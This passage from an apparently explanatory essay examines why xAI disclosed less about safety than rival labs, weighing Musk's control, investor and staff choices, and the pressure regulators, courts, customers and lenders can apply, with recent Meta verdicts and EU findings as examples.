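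But labs facing the same rivals and similar laws have made different choices. xAI signed less of the European Union's code of practice than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did, and it published its Grok 4 safety report late. Matching them would hardly have slowed xAI down, so competition is a poor excuse for doing less. I think competition explains much of xAI's speed, but Musk's preferences better explain why it disclosed so little.

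Four companies are too few to separate the explanations cleanly, partly because founders choose their companies' structures. Sutskever testified that when OpenAI's founders discussed creating a for-profit in 2017, Musk insisted on control and a majority of the economic interests. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that the co-founders felt no single person should control advanced AI. Altman was a defendant in the case, so his account isn't neutral, but if it's right, Musk's determination to be in control may have shaped both xAI's voting rights and its releases.

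Investors also choose which founders to back. Anthropic's investors knew that it described safety as its purpose, while xAI's were largely betting on Musk. Even with a trust like Anthropic's, xAI would not have had Anthropic's investors or staff.

The available evidence also leaves out private conversations. Nobody has yet questioned xAI's investors in public about what they told Musk in January 2026. Much of the best evidence about OpenAI's crisis came from testimony under oath two and a half years after it.

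### Pressure that needs no votes

Musk's shares don't protect him from people who aren't shareholders. Their powers vary, as do the conditions under which they would use them.

| Source of pressure | What it can do without a vote | Main limit at xAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulators | Fine SpaceX, block Grok or require changes to it | They usually act after the harm |
| Courts | Award damages and order changes to a product | Cases take years |
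| Large customers | Leave, or demand safeguards in a contract | Anthropic, a very large customer, rents computers and has no obvious need for Grok |
| Staff | Resign together or report problems | The co-founders left over time, not in one organized protest |
| Lenders | Charge more or set conditions on the next loan | They worry mainly about repayment |

Staff can act fastest, as they did at OpenAI in 2023. They succeeded there because nearly all of them threatened to quit at the same time and had another employer ready to hire them. All 11 of Musk's co-founders left xAI without winning any publicly known change to its safety practices, though some may not have wanted one.

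Courts and regulators can put pressure on a company even when its founder always wins the shareholder vote, as Meta's recent experience shows. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading users about safety, and the next day a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million for the harmful design of Meta's and YouTube's platforms. Meta's stock fell 8% after the verdicts, according to Proxy Impact. That drop took about $120 billion off the company's value of roughly $1.5 trillion, more than 300 times the two awards combined, though other news may have contributed. New Mexico then asked a judge to require age checks and other design changes, which would go well beyond the report that Meta's shareholders had declined to request.

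Insurance may not protect xAI from the cost of lawsuits over Grok. A Delaware court ruled that Meta's insurers didn't have to defend the company against child-safety claims, because the claims arose from deliberate design choices. An insurer could try the same argument about Grok's "Spicy" mode, which xAI chose to offer.

European regulators can also demand specific changes. In April 2026 they provisionally found that Meta had failed to keep children under 13 off Instagram and Facebook. The finding could lead to a fine of up to 6% of Meta's annual worldwide revenue under the Digital Services Act, which also applies to X. If regulators counted all of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, a 6% fine on X would be about $1.1 billion, and they could impose further penalties until X complied.
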